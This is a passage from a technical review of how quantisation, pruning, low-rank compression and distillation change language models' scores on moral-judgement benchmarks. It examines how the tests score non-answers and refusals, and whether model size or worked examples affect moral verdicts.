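At 2 bits, the model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, with or without examples, whereas the low-rank models fell far below chance on the moral test. At 3 bits, it had lost about five points, but examples helped it no more than they helped the original. In the versions with 7 billion and 70 billion weights, the gain from five examples also changed by less than one point between 16 bits and 3 bits.

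We would expect this if the large gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores in the low-rank study came mainly from missing answers. The comparison is indirect because it involves a different kind of compression and mostly questions about academic subjects. Repeating the low-rank test with label probabilities would show whether the gap disappears there too.

### Measures on which non-answers look good

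Some measures have the opposite fault and make a model look better when it fails to answer. In their tests with jailbreaking instructions, Asante and colleagues report the share of wrong acts that a model calls "not wrong". A model that wrote only broken text would score 0% on this measure, the same as a model that resisted every attempt to mislead it.

This makes some of their comparisons hard to interpret. The seven-billion-weight base model called 10.20% of wrong acts "not wrong", and the same model fine-tuned on maths did so for 91.80%. Fine-tuning may have made the model easier to mislead, more likely to give an answer at all, or both. Coverage figures would separate the two effects.

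Testing only wrong acts also makes it hard to tell better judgment from a greater tendency to answer "yes". Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju asked four small models whether each of 983 wrong acts was against human morality, and measured how often the models answered "no". A model that always answered "yes" would therefore have an error rate of zero. Training on people's preferences between pairs of answers reduced the average error rate from 56.8% to about 40%. But the same training raised the models' rate of agreement with stereotyped statements from below 40% to above 80%, so they may simply have become more inclined to say "yes". A test that included acceptable acts would show whether the models had also begun to condemn those.

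### What each explanation means for the three views

If missing answers caused the lowest scores, those scores can't serve as the most striking evidence that compression removes moral judgement. The best remaining evidence is that SVD's few-shot scores fall as compression gets heavier.

There is support for one claim of the view that judgement survives compression and examples bring it out, namely that the ability to follow an instruction fails early. The view still needs evidence that the model's verdicts are good when it gives them. At 50% compression, SVD's few-shot score is only 3.3 points above the score for always answering "not wrong". Unless many answers were missing there too, little judgement had survived for the examples to bring out.

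If wording and examples produce much of the score, a different instruction or answer format should restore many of the missing answers without any examples. Rodionov and colleagues used prompts that might do this, telling GPT-4 to give a definitive answer and, where the matter depended on personal preference, to answer as an average American would. Such a prompt may get more answers, but it also changes the question from whether an act is wrong to what other people would say about it.

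Reversed verdicts would be a problem for the view that judgement disappears, because a model with no judgement should be guessing. They would fit somewhat better with the view that judgement survives, since the model would still be separating wrong acts from acceptable ones. Correct examples would then only have to show it which label goes with which kind of act, and its score should rise to about 87%, but it rose only to 56.71%. If the model had merely confused the two labels, as the view about wording might suggest, replacing them with "unacceptable" and "acceptable" could correct the verdicts.

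### The results that would settle the question

To decide between these explanations, a study would need to report three things for the original and compressed models, both with and without examples. One is coverage, with refusals counted separately from irrelevant or broken text. Another is accuracy on the answered items, given separately for acts labelled "wrong" and "not wrong". The third is the probability of each label on all 2,109 items, including those for which the model wrote no usable answer. For SVD at 50% without examples, the main possibilities would look like this:

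| What happened to the model | Coverage | Accuracy on answered items | Accuracy from label probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lost its judgement and often failed to answer | About 26% | About 50% | About 50% |
| It kept its judgement but seldom expressed it | Below 26% | Well above 50% | Well above 50% |
| It reversed its verdicts | High | About 13% | About 13% |

A strong preference for one label could make the last column misleading, because a model that always favours "wrong" will score near 50% even if its preference is stronger for wrong acts. To avoid this, the tester can pair each of the 983 wrong acts with each of the 1,126 acceptable ones and count how often the model favours "wrong" more strongly for the wrong act. A constant preference affects both acts equally, so it cancels out. A result of 50% would mean the probabilities contain no information about the labels, and a result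 far below 50% would confirm a reversal.

The probabilities would also show how strongly the model favoured each verdict. Li, Ning and colleagues found that when quantisation changed the answers of OPT-30B, an older model, on a two-option language test, the model had usually given the two options nearly equal scores beforehand. A change in such a close verdict is weak evidence that the model's judgement has got worse.

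Reading 100 of the compressed model's zero-shot outputs, chosen at random from the full test, would be enough to tell missing answers from reversed verdicts. If the model gave usable answers to only 26% of items and guessed on those, about 74 of the outputs would contain no usable label. If it answered nearly every item but reversed its verdicts, nearly all of the outputs would contain a label, and about 87 would be wrong.

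## Whether the damage depends on the compression method

The low-rank results come from one original model and one kind of compression. Tests of other methods show that the damage depends heavily on the method. Rounding a model's weights to 8 or 4 bits usually leaves its ethics scores almost unchanged, while removing half the weights can lower them sharply. The size of the change, and sometimes its direction, also depends on the model and on how testers count non-answers.

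### Three models cut to half size

Hong, Duan and colleagues ran the first broad test in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024). They compressed LLaMA-2 base, LLaMA-2 Chat and Vicuna, each with 13 billion weights. They quantised the models from 16 bits per weight to 8, using either AWQ or GPTQ. They also pruned half the weights in the 2:4 pattern, using SparseGPT, Wanda or magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero. Quantisation and pruning each nominally halved the model's size.

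The tests come from DecodingTrust, whose ethics score combines zero-shot accuracy, few-shot accuracy and resistance to two kinds of misleading text. The table gives the change in that score, in points out of 100, compared with the uncompressed model.

| Method | LLaMA-2, base | LLaMA-2 Chat | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 8 bits | 0.0 | −0.8 | +0.5 |
| GPTQ, 8 bits | −0.1 | −0.4 | +1.1 |
| Magnitude pruning, 2:4 | −22.9 | −40.2 | −9.2 |
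| SparseGPT, 2:4 | −13.0 | −14.8 | +18.2 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | −17.8 | −31.8 | +22.3 |

Quantisation to 8 bits never changed the score by much more than a point. Pruning lowered it in seven of nine cases, and magnitude pruning did worst on all three models.

The two pruned Vicuna models that gained about 20 points also lost 15 and 19 points on MMLU, the general exam. A model that has become much worse at answering questions has probably not become much better at moral judgement, so the scoring should be checked.

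### How the scoring rewards non-answers

DecodingTrust's ethics chapter leaves non-answers out of its accuracy figures. Hong and colleagues changed this rule because their models often refused to answer, and leaving out refusals would have given some models far fewer scored items than others. They counted each refusal as a judgement that the act was wrong, since a model may refuse because it recognises something immoral. But they define a refusal as any response outside the permitted answers, so even broken text can count as judging an act wrong. They acknowledge that a refusal in this sense may only mean that the model did not understand the question.

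To see how much this could matter, suppose that they used the 2,109 short ETHICS items and gave the four tests equal weight, as Wang and colleagues did. A model that calls every act wrong would score 46.6% on each accuracy test. It would also get full marks on both tests with misleading text, because these contain only wrong acts. Its ethics score would be

(46.6 + 46.6 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 73.3

A model that wrote only gibberish would get the same score. One that called every act "not wrong" would get

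(53.4 + 53.4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 26.7

A change in the label a model prefers could thus move its score by up to 47 points in either direction, even if its ability to tell the two kinds of act apart stayed the same. Vicuna's gains and most of the losses in the table are well within that range. Label preference may not explain every change, though. The uncompressed LLaMA-2 Chat scored 54.1, so magnitude pruning lowered its score to about 14, which is less than a model would score by always answering "not wrong". Either the formula differed from the one assumed here, or the pruned model often gave the opposite of the correct label.

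The rule also hides the kind of collapse Asante and colleagues found. If their SVD model at 50% gave a usable label for only 26% of items and guessed on those, it would have scored about 47% under this rule instead of 12.84%.

### Four bits and three bits

Hong and colleagues also quantised LLaMA-2 Chat to 4 and 3 bits. They repeated each run three times with different calibration text, a small sample that the method passes through the model to decide how to round its weights. At 4 bits, the ethics score rose from 54.1 to 62.8 with AWQ and to 76.3 with GPTQ, although the GPTQ score varied by more than five points depending on the calibration text.

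Hong and colleagues trace the GPTQ gain largely to the test with evasive sentences, such as "But it was accidental." The 4-bit model called fewer wrong acts acceptable and refused less often. Refusals count as correct on this test, so refusing less cannot have raised the score. The model must have answered "wrong" more often. The researchers suggest that moderate quantisation brings out moral knowledge hidden in the original model, and they illustrate this with one example.

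A simpler explanation is that quantisation made the model more likely to label any act "wrong". The evasive test has no acceptable acts that would expose this tendency, and 76.3 is only three points above the estimated score for labelling everything "wrong".

The separate zero-shot and few-shot results for LLaMA-2 Chat are more useful for comparison with the low-rank study. Zero-shot accuracy fell as the number of bits decreased, but adding examples to the prompt made up for the loss. With examples, the 3-bit AWQ version did as well as the original. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores can therefore widen under quantisation too, at least in this model. Hong and colleagues show these results only in charts, so it is hard to say how much the gap widened.

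They contradict themselves about the misleading-text tests at 3 bits. In the discussion, they write that 3-bit quantisation made the model more resistant to evasive sentences and less resistant to jailbreaking instructions. In the list of findings that follows, they write the opposite on both points.

The two quantisation methods differed most at 3 bits in how well the model followed instructions. Hong and colleagues measured this with MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The original model scored 7.00. At 4 bits, AWQ scored 6.73 and GPTQ 6.55, but at 3 bits AWQ scored 6.42 while GPTQ fell to 2.89. On a film-review test, the 3-bit GPTQ model wrote "neg" or "pos", or nothing, when the prompt asked for "negative" or "positive". A strict parser would treat all of these as non-answers, although "neg" is a clear verdict.

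### UniComp's tests on newer models

Von Rad and colleagues compared pruning, quantisation and distillation on the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights and Qwen2.5 with seven billion. Their ethics tests come from *TrustLLM* (2024), a large collection of trust and safety tests, and have three parts of equal weight:

- Implicit ethics is the average accuracy on items from ETHICS and Social Chemistry 101.
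- Explicit ethics uses the scenarios in MoralChoice.
- Awareness covers the model's understanding of itself and of other people.

For each part, the compressed model's score is divided by the original's. The overall ethics score is the average of the three ratios, so 100% means no overall loss. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1, in per cent. The last column gives the compressed model's performance on a separate test of following instructions, as a share of the original's.

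| Version of Llama 3.1 | Overall ethics score | ETHICS | Social Chemistry | MoralChoice | Awareness | Instruction following kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 66.18 | 62.77 | 98.61 | 81.10 | 100 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 100.33 | 65.92 | 61.09 | 98.39 | 81.59 | 100.00 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.32 | 65.86 | 59.53 | 98.40 | 80.17 | 89.41 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 96.00 | 66.52 | 53.73 | 96.34 | 77.09 | 96.47 |
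| SparseGPT, 50% | 96.31 | 67.83 | 67.26 | 93.58 | 70.59 | 88.25 |
| Wanda, 50% | 89.09 | 69.74 | 66.83 | 90.13 | 54.89 | 72.96 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 82.48 | 66.23 | 64.13 | 90.57 | 42.46 | 51.78 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 72.02 | 54.61 | 64.04 | 79.81 | 33.37 | 43.52 |
| Minitron-Width, distilled | 86.19 | 63.89 | 56.22 | 77.67 | 68.67 | 44.72 |
| Minitron-Depth, distilled | 81.73 | 46.11 | 50.40 | 77.92 | 72.76 | 49.42 |

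The rows marked 50% show results for unstructured pruning. Pruning in the 2:4 pattern removes the same number of weights but did more harm with both methods. Quantisation to 4 bits kept 99% to 100% of the ethics score, although it shrinks the model more. In the efficiency tests, the 4-bit models took up 5.4 gigabytes on disk, while the pruned models took up 15 gigabytes, the same as the original.

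SmoothQuant, which uses 8 bits for both the weights and the signals passing through the network, is a partial exception among the quantised models. It lowered accuracy on Social Chemistry by nine points, about three times the standard error for a test of 500 items.

An earlier comparison, *LLMCBench* (2024), also found that quantised models kept more of their trustworthiness than pruned ones. It adds little about moral judgement, because its trust tests covered truthfulness and resistance to altered text.

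### Where the pruned model lost its points

Llama 3.1's ethics score fell by 28% after Wanda's 2:4 pruning. Most of the loss came from awareness, which has little to do with telling right from wrong. The model kept 94% of its score on implicit ethics, 81% on MoralChoice and 41% on awareness. Each part has a weight of one third, so the shortfalls contribute about 2, 6 and 20 points to the loss.

The 11.6-point drop in ETHICS accuracy is real, at nearly four times its standard error on 500 items. The average understates it because of the small rise on Social Chemistry. With unstructured Wanda pruning, ETHICS accuracy rose by 3.6 points, little more than one standard error, which could easily be chance. The safest reading is that removing half the weights without a fixed pattern did no measurable harm to these verdicts, but removing them in the 2:4 pattern did harm with one of the two methods.

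Some details of the scoring are unclear. Accuracy on 500 items must be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, but none of the 19 published ETHICS scores is. Von Rad and colleagues must have left out some outputs or averaged over groups of different sizes. They also report an implicit-ethics average of 63.13 for the original Llama 3.1, but its two scores average 64.48. Using the higher figure would lower the overall ethics scores of the compressed versions by less than a point.

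In the MoralChoice column, TrustLLM scores high-ambiguity scenarios by how often a model refuses to choose. The original Llama 3.1 scored 98.24% on these and the 2:4 Wanda version 80.00%, so the pruned model seems to have picked an action more often. TrustLLM counts this as worse performance, whereas on an ETHICS item a refusal gives no usable verdict. On low-ambiguity scenarios, where one action is clearly better, accuracy fell from 98.98% to 79.62% after pruning, which is stronger evidence of damage to the model's moral choices.

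### What the awareness tests measure

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), which uses the same tests, describes awareness as the ability to recognise roles and limitations, interpret human emotions and consider other perspectives. Two invented examples are "Can you taste the soup I just made?", which tests limitations, and "How is a man likely to feel when his brother forgets his birthday?", which tests emotions. A model could get both questions wrong and still correctly answer that stealing is wrong.

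The 2:4 Wanda model did much worse on all three kinds of question. Its score on perspectives fell from 99.33% to 48.44%, on emotions from 91.50% to 35.50%, and on its own capabilities from 52.50% to 16.17%. With unstructured Wanda pruning, the capabilities score was even lower, at 13.17%, but the emotions score fell only to 79.50%.

These falls may reflect lost understanding or a failure to answer in the expected form. Either way, the ethics score's drop to 72% could mislead on its own, because the ETHICS and Social Chemistry results do not support the conclusion that pruning removed over a quarter of the model's moral judgement.

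Whether pruning damages moral judgement depends on the model as well as the method. Qwen2.5 kept 92% of its ethics score after the same 2:4 Wanda pruning. Its ETHICS accuracy was 72.47% before compression and between 68.77% and 74.83% in all eight compressed versions. These differences are small enough to be chance.

### Distilled models

Distilled models' scores fell in a different area. NVIDIA made both Minitron models by pruning Llama 3.1 to about half its size and then distilling a larger teacher into the pruned model. It narrowed the layers for Minitron-Width and removed the second half of them for Minitron-Depth.

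Two models with almost the same overall ethics score can have quite different faults. The Depth version scored 81.73%, almost the same as the model pruned with SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern. The Depth version kept 90% of its awareness score but fell by 12 points on Social Chemistry and by 20 on ETHICS, to 46.11%, which is close to what guessing would earn on a balanced two-way test. The SparseGPT model kept all of its ETHICS accuracy but lost nearly half of its awareness score.

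Minitron-Width had the same kind of training and lost only 2.3 points on ETHICS, so distillation alone does not explain the Depth version's result. Removing whole layers seems to matter more. A model processes a question one layer at a time, so removing half of the layers removes half of the steps between the question and the answer. Von Rad and colleagues found that where layers were removed mattered less than how many were removed, though they measured general performance and did not test moral items.

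A Low-Rank Clone student made from Qwen2.5 did better. Low-Rank Clone learns how to shrink the teacher's matrices during training, whereas Minitron starts from an already pruned network. The student scored 72.26% on ETHICS, close to the original's 72.47%, and kept 94.56% of the overall ethics score. Its main losses were in awareness of its own capabilities, which fell from 74.17% to 49.50%, and in refusing to choose in high-ambiguity scenarios. Qwen2.5 also withstood pruning better than Llama 3.1, so the comparison does not show that Low-Rank Clone is the better method.

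### Ethics scores and general performance

If compression damaged moral judgement in particular, some models would keep their general abilities but score lower on ethics. Von Rad and colleagues looked for this pattern with a rank correlation. They ranked the 17 compressed models by how much general performance each had kept, ranked them again by each trust score, and compared the two orders.

Scores for ethics, truthfulness and robustness correlated strongly with general performance (0.73 to 0.90), but safety scores, which include resistance to jailbreaking, did not (−0.04). For example, Llama 3.1 quantised with GPTQ kept 99% of its ethics score and nearly all its knowledge, but its score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 86.97% to 37.00%. The exact size of that fall is uncertain because the test's automatic judge agreed with a human on only eight of 13 sampled answers.

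The strong result for ethics comes mostly from the parts of the score that do not involve moral verdicts, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that moral judgement declines along with other abilities. We can recalculate the result from the published tables, measuring general performance as the average of the scores for knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, and multilingual and cultural tasks.

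| Measure | Rank correlation with general performance |
|---|---|
| Overall ethics score | 0.90 |
| Awareness alone | 0.88 |
| ETHICS accuracy alone | 0.34 |

With 17 models, a correlation of 0.34 could easily be chance, but this does not show that moral verdicts are independent of general ability. Fifteen of the models kept between 94% and 106% of their original ETHICS accuracy, and differences that small are mostly noise, so their ranking means little. Large losses of general ability often left these verdicts almost unchanged. The two exceptions were Minitron-Depth and the Llama 3.1 model pruned with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern, both of which also lost much of their general performance.

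### Losing the ability to follow instructions

If judgement survives compression, a model should lose its ability to follow instructions before it loses its moral knowledge. UniComp gives some direct support for this. Von Rad and colleagues measured instruction following with IFBench, whose 300 prompts set precise conditions that an answer has to meet. The original Llama 3.1 succeeded on 28.33% of them, and the version pruned with 2:4 SparseGPT succeeded on 14.67%. Yet the pruned model scored 66.23% on ETHICS, no lower than the original, even though the ETHICS prompts probably contained no examples.

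However, instruction following is a poor guide to the size of the damage. Four versions of Llama 3.1 kept between 43% and 52% of the original's instruction following, but their accuracy on ETHICS ranged from 46.11% to 66.23%. The retention figures are also rough because they come from only 300 prompts. For the 2:4 Wanda model, the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 59%.

How the answers were scored may explain why moral verdicts could survive pruning. On IFBench, a program checks whether an answer meets conditions exactly. On ETHICS, GPT-4o read each answer and recorded the model's verdict, agreeing with a human on about 95% of a small sample. A model that answered "That was a rotten thing to do" instead of "wrong" could therefore still get credit. With a strict parser, the same pruned model might have appeared to lose much of its moral judgement.

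### Why rounding does less harm than removal

Rounding changes a weight within the grid's range by at most half a grid step, while pruning sets the weight to zero and so changes it by its full size.

Rounding the weights 0.62, −0.27, 0.14 and −0.48 to a grid with steps of 0.2 gives 0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.4. The squared errors add up to 0.015, about 2% of the sum of the squared weights. Pruning the original weights in the 2:4 pattern instead sets −0.27 and 0.14 to zero and leaves the other two unchanged. The squared errors then add up to 0.093, or 13%.

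Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning vs Quantization*, worked out the same comparison for weights that follow a normal distribution, which is roughly true of many networks. They measure the damage with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(average squared weight / average squared error)

The paper compares methods that save the same amount of memory in theory, such as rounding weights from 16 bits to 4 and pruning (removing) 75% of them. The signal-to-noise ratio is 19.1 decibels after rounding and 5.6 after pruning, which means the squared error is about 1.2% of the squared weights after rounding and 28% after pruning.

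UniComp's comparison was easier on pruning, because the pruned models lost only half their weights. For a normal distribution with a variance of 1, removing the half closest to zero means removing every weight between −0.674 and 0.674. The height of the curve at those points is 0.318, and the average squared error is

0.5 − 2 × 0.674 × 0.318 = 0.071

or about 7%. The 2:4 pattern sometimes forces the removal of large weights, and the same calculation for random groups of four gives about 13%.

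Methods with larger errors preserved less of Llama 3.1's ethics score. Rounding to 4 bits (1.2% error) kept 99% to 100% of the score, unstructured pruning (7%) kept 89% to 96%, and 2:4 pruning (13%) kept 72% to 82%. Each extra bit cuts the rounding error to roughly a quarter, so the error at 8 bits is around 0.01%, which fits the tiny changes that Hong and colleagues found.

Rounding does not always do less harm than pruning. A few very large weights stretch the range that the rounding grid must cover, which makes every step wider, but they don't affect which small weights pruning removes. Kuzmin and colleagues found that pruning can do less harm at around 2 to 3 bits per weight if a layer has many such outliers. Such outliers may partly explain why quantised models deteriorate so quickly below 4 bits.

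Errors in the weights also leave much of the damage unexplained. Wanda and SparseGPT removed the same share of weights in the same pattern, but Llama 3.1 scored 11.6 points lower on ETHICS with Wanda than with SparseGPT. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights, which may explain the difference.

The calibration text also matters. When von Rad and colleagues calibrated SparseGPT on reasoning problems instead of general web text, the pruned Llama 3.1 solved 55% of a set of school maths problems, up from 37%. They did not calibrate on moral questions, but the maths result suggests that some of the damage to ethics scores may also be avoidable.

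### Stable scores and changed verdicts

A quantised model can keep nearly the same score and still change many of its answers. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites Dutta and colleagues, who found that 5% to 13.6% of answers switched between correct and incorrect after quantisation, even when accuracy fell by less than two points. At that rate, 25 to 68 verdicts would change on a test of 500 moral items, while the number of correct verdicts would fall by fewer than 10.

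Hua and colleagues found that quantisation changed answers on bias tests 3 to 11 times as often when the original model was uncertain as when it was confident. If this holds for moral questions, most of the changed verdicts would be on close cases, which ETHICS largely leaves out. The stable ETHICS scores of 4-bit models are therefore only weak evidence that quantisation preserves verdicts on dilemmas, though they are good evidence that it preserves verdicts on obvious wrongs.

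### Which tests included examples

Most of this evidence cannot show whether solved examples help a compressed model. Von Rad and colleagues mention such examples only for their reasoning tests, so their ethics results appear to be zero-shot. Lin and colleagues took their ethics tests from the same collection, and their results are probably zero-shot too.

Asante and colleagues tested low-rank models in both zero-shot and few-shot settings. Hong and colleagues did the same for quantised versions of LLaMA-2 Chat, but for pruned models they published only the combined ethics score, which mixes zero-shot and few-shot accuracy with results from tests that use misleading text.

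So none of these studies measured how much examples help a pruned or distilled model answer moral questions. The Llama 3.1 model pruned with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern would be a good model to test this on. It lost 11.6 points on ETHICS, enough for a recovery to be visible, and before pruning it scored well above chance, unlike the original model in the low-rank study.

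## Whether models built small judge worse than large ones

Models trained at a small size have little capacity but no damage from compression, so they show the effect of size alone. Agreement with human moral labels is lower in smaller models, but the decline is gradual, and no result resembles the fall to 5% that Asante and colleagues found after low-rank compression.

### Scores by size

Lin and colleagues tested instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models in four sizes and Llama 3.2 models in two sizes. They also rounded each model's weights to 4 bits with AWQ and GPTQ. The table gives the models' combined ethics scores as percentages.

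| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits, AWQ | 4 bits, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 65.71 | 57.56 | 69.26 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 77.52 | 73.83 | 78.63 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 80.13 | 79.00 | 80.43 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 83.78 | 83.79 | 83.87 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 73.98 | 69.71 | 72.32 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 82.88 | 81.27 | 81.93 |

At 16-bit precision, most of the difference in scores between the Qwen2.5 models is among the smallest ones. Each doubling in size adds about 7.5 points between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and about three points above that.

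The model with half a billion weights therefore scores 18 points lower than the one with seven billion, which is 14 times its size. This counts against the idea that lost capacity alone caused the collapse in the low-rank study, because the compressed LLaMA-2 models probably still had billions of weights. But the comparison is loose, because the two studies used different tests and Asante and colleagues compressed a base model.

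Factors other than size also separate these models. Llama 3.2 with three billion weights scored slightly higher than Llama 3.1 with eight billion (81.29%). Among models with about half a billion weights, Qwen2.5 scored 65.71%, h2o-danube3 61.92% and MobiLlama 55.79%. This ten-point spread is wider than the gap between the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and seven billion weights, so how developers train a small model can matter as much as a several-fold difference in size.

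### Small models against compressed large ones

Rounding with AWQ did more harm to smaller models. It lowered the scores of the four Qwen2.5 models, from the smallest model to the largest, by 8.2, 3.7, 1.1 and 0 points, and the two Llama models show the same pattern. GPTQ, however, raised the score of the smallest Qwen2.5 model by 3.5 points. Rounding cannot add moral knowledge, so this gain more likely reflects chance or a change in how the model answers. Lin and colleagues give no margins of error, and Hong and colleagues found that the choice of calibration text alone could move an ethics score by more than five points.

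GPTQ also did little harm at 3 bits. The Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights scored 77.31% and 80.02%, almost the same as before rounding. In the earlier tests by Hong and colleagues, 3-bit GPTQ badly damaged LLaMA-2 Chat's ability to follow instructions. Either the newer models withstand rounding better, or these ethics tests are not sensitive to that kind of damage.

Someone with a fixed amount of memory can choose between a small model at full precision and a larger one with rounded weights. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights at 4 bits needs less memory than the half-billion version at 16 bits, and it scored 8 points higher with AWQ and 13 higher with GPTQ. The 7-billion version at 4 bits takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, slightly more than the 3 gigabytes of the 1.5-billion version at 16 bits, and it scored 83.87% with GPTQ, against 77.52% for the smaller model. The larger model may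 be somewhat slower. Lin and colleagues put the 4-bit 1.5-billion version's time per token at up to about 1.5 times that of the half-billion version on a consumer graphics card.

Results for pruned models are less consistent. Lin and colleagues removed half the weights of Llama 3.1 in the 2:4 pattern, leaving about four billion. The model then scored 66.02% when pruned with SparseGPT and 59.61% with Wanda, well below the 73.98% of the unpruned Llama 3.2 with only one billion weights. Here the damage from pruning mattered much more than the number of weights left. But Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights still scored about 82% after the same pruning, higher than the unpruned three-billion version. Choosing between a pruned large model and an unpruned small one therefore requires testing both.

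### Teaching a small model with a larger one

Distillation raised the three-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model's score from 80.13% to 82.12%, closing just over half of the gap to its seven-billion-weight teacher. Lin and colleagues report no repeated runs, and the gain is smaller than the one the half-billion-weight model happened to show after rounding.

They also did not train a copy of the student on the same texts without the teacher, so the extra training may explain some of the improvement. The student's robustness and fairness scores suggest this. The student was already better than the teacher on both, and distillation widened its lead. Its fairness score rose from 29.99% to 32.45%, while the teacher's was 28.33%. If the student had only learned to imitate its teacher, its scores should have moved towards the teacher's.

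Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, trained a student model, Llama 3.2 with three billion weights, on written reasoning as well as verdicts. The teachers were Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and Mistral Large with 123 billion. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, including the deontology part of ETHICS, and rose most when the teacher used first-principles reasoning. The trained student is compared only with the student before training, so the result does not show whether adding the reasoning improved accuracy more than training on the verdicts alone would have.

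In the same study, Chakraborty and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether small models benefit more than large ones from this kind of help. They gave 12 open models a zero-shot prompt that led them through first-principles reasoning, which raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points compared with asking for a label alone. In the introduction, they write that small and medium-sized models benefited disproportionately, but in the analysis they write that larger models, such as Mistral Large, benefited more than small ones, such as Llama 3.2.

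### Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict

All these scores are based on models' verdicts. *MoReBench* (2025) grades the reasoning that leads to a verdict, and larger models do not reliably score higher on it. For each of the benchmark's 1,000 dilemmas, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed them. In one dilemma, an AI chess tutor must decide whether to give students less help because they depend on it too much. One criterion is whether the reasoning connects the students' weaker independent thinking with worse tournament results.

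Each criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, which is negative if a good answer should avoid what the criterion describes. A language model checks which criteria a text meets, and it agreed with a human expert about as well as a second expert did. The score is the share of the total weight that the text earns by meeting the positive criteria and avoiding the negative ones.

Another dilemma is whether to make yourself eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. Suppose two models both advise eating a little, one in a single sentence and the other at length, and the rubric has only five criteria.

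| Invented criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the friend's feelings | +3 | Meets it | Meets it |
| Considers the guest's discomfort | +2 | Misses it | Meets it |
| Suggests a kind way to decline | +2 | Misses it | Meets it |
| Explains why honesty matters between friends | +1 | Misses it | Misses it |
| Recommends mocking the food | −2 | Avoids it | Avoids it |

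The weights add up to 10, ignoring the minus sign. The short answer earns 3 + 2 = 5, or 50%, and the long one earns 9, or 90%. A test that scored only the verdicts would rate the two answers equally. A model could also reach the opposite verdict and still get 90%, because the score does not depend on the conclusion. The researchers checked this by having experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

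Longer texts have more chances to meet criteria, so *MoReBench* also reports a corrected score:

corrected score = score × 1,000 / average length in characters

If the short answer has 500 characters and the long one 3,000, the corrected scores are 100 and 30. The correction can therefore completely reverse the ranking, as it did in both model families whose sizes are public.

| Model | Reasoning before the answer, % | Average length, characters | Corrected score | Final answer, % |
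|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20 billion weights | 57.7 | 2,338 | 24.7 | 71.7 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 50.8 | 1,272 | 39.9 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 70.3 | 3,691 | 19.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 69.8 | 3,164 | 22.1 | 77.6 |

The largest model came first in four of the five families tested with the correction, but in none without it. The researchers suggest that large models can do more of their reasoning internally and so write less of it down. This is plausible, but the corrected score depends so heavily on length that it mostly measures how briefly a model wrote. The pattern is no clearer for the final answers, where the largest model came first in two families without the correction and in two with it.

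*MoReBench* also compares its scores with those from tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and user preference. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22 for reasoning scores and from −0.12 to 0.43 for final answers. The researchers conclude that general ability does not predict moral reasoning. However, with 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value from about −0.35 to 0.67, so a fairly strong link remains possible.

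The data on reasoning are also uneven, because developers of closed models mostly publish summaries of the reasoning, whereas the full reasoning of open models is available. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1% on its reasoning, among the lowest results, but 74.3% on its final answers, among the highest. Its low reasoning score may be due to what Google chose to show.

The *MoReBench* results therefore do not contradict those of Lin and colleagues. The smallest model of known size in *MoReBench* has 20 billion weights, nearly three times as many as the largest Qwen2.5 model they tested, so the benchmark provides no evidence on how models with one or two billion weights reason. The two studies also measure different abilities, since a model can know that reading a friend's diary is wrong but explain it badly, or list every relevant consideration and then misjudge an easy case.

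Reasoning and verdicts are still connected. In one experiment, researchers replaced three models' reasoning with an expert's argument for the action the model had not chosen. The models then switched to that action in 81% to 92% of cases. When the expert argued for the action the model had already chosen, its choice changed in at most 10% of cases.

### Whether small models gain more from examples

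In *Large Language Models meet moral values* (2025), Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues tested how well models, from Llama 2 with seven billion weights up to GPT-4, identify the moral values (care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity) that a Reddit comment expresses. This differs from judging an act, because a comment like "She abandoned her own team" expresses loyalty whether or not she did anything wrong.

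The table gives F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the five values for prompts without examples. With the single prompt, the model had to decide whether the comment had any moral content and name the values at the same time. The double prompt split this into two questions.

| Model | Single prompt | Double prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.24 | 0.43 |
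| Mixtral, made up of eight 7-billion-weight networks | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Larger models generally did better, but with the double prompt Mistral came within 0.02 of a Llama model ten times its size. It also beat Llama 2, which is equally large, by 0.14.

Bulla and colleagues tried examples with only two of these models, Mistral and Mixtral. They report that adding 12 examples to the single prompt raised Mistral's score from 0.34 to 0.41 and Mixtral's from 0.43 to 0.48. They conclude that smaller models respond more to examples. Gains of 0.07 and 0.05 would be weak support for this, especially since Mistral had more room to improve.

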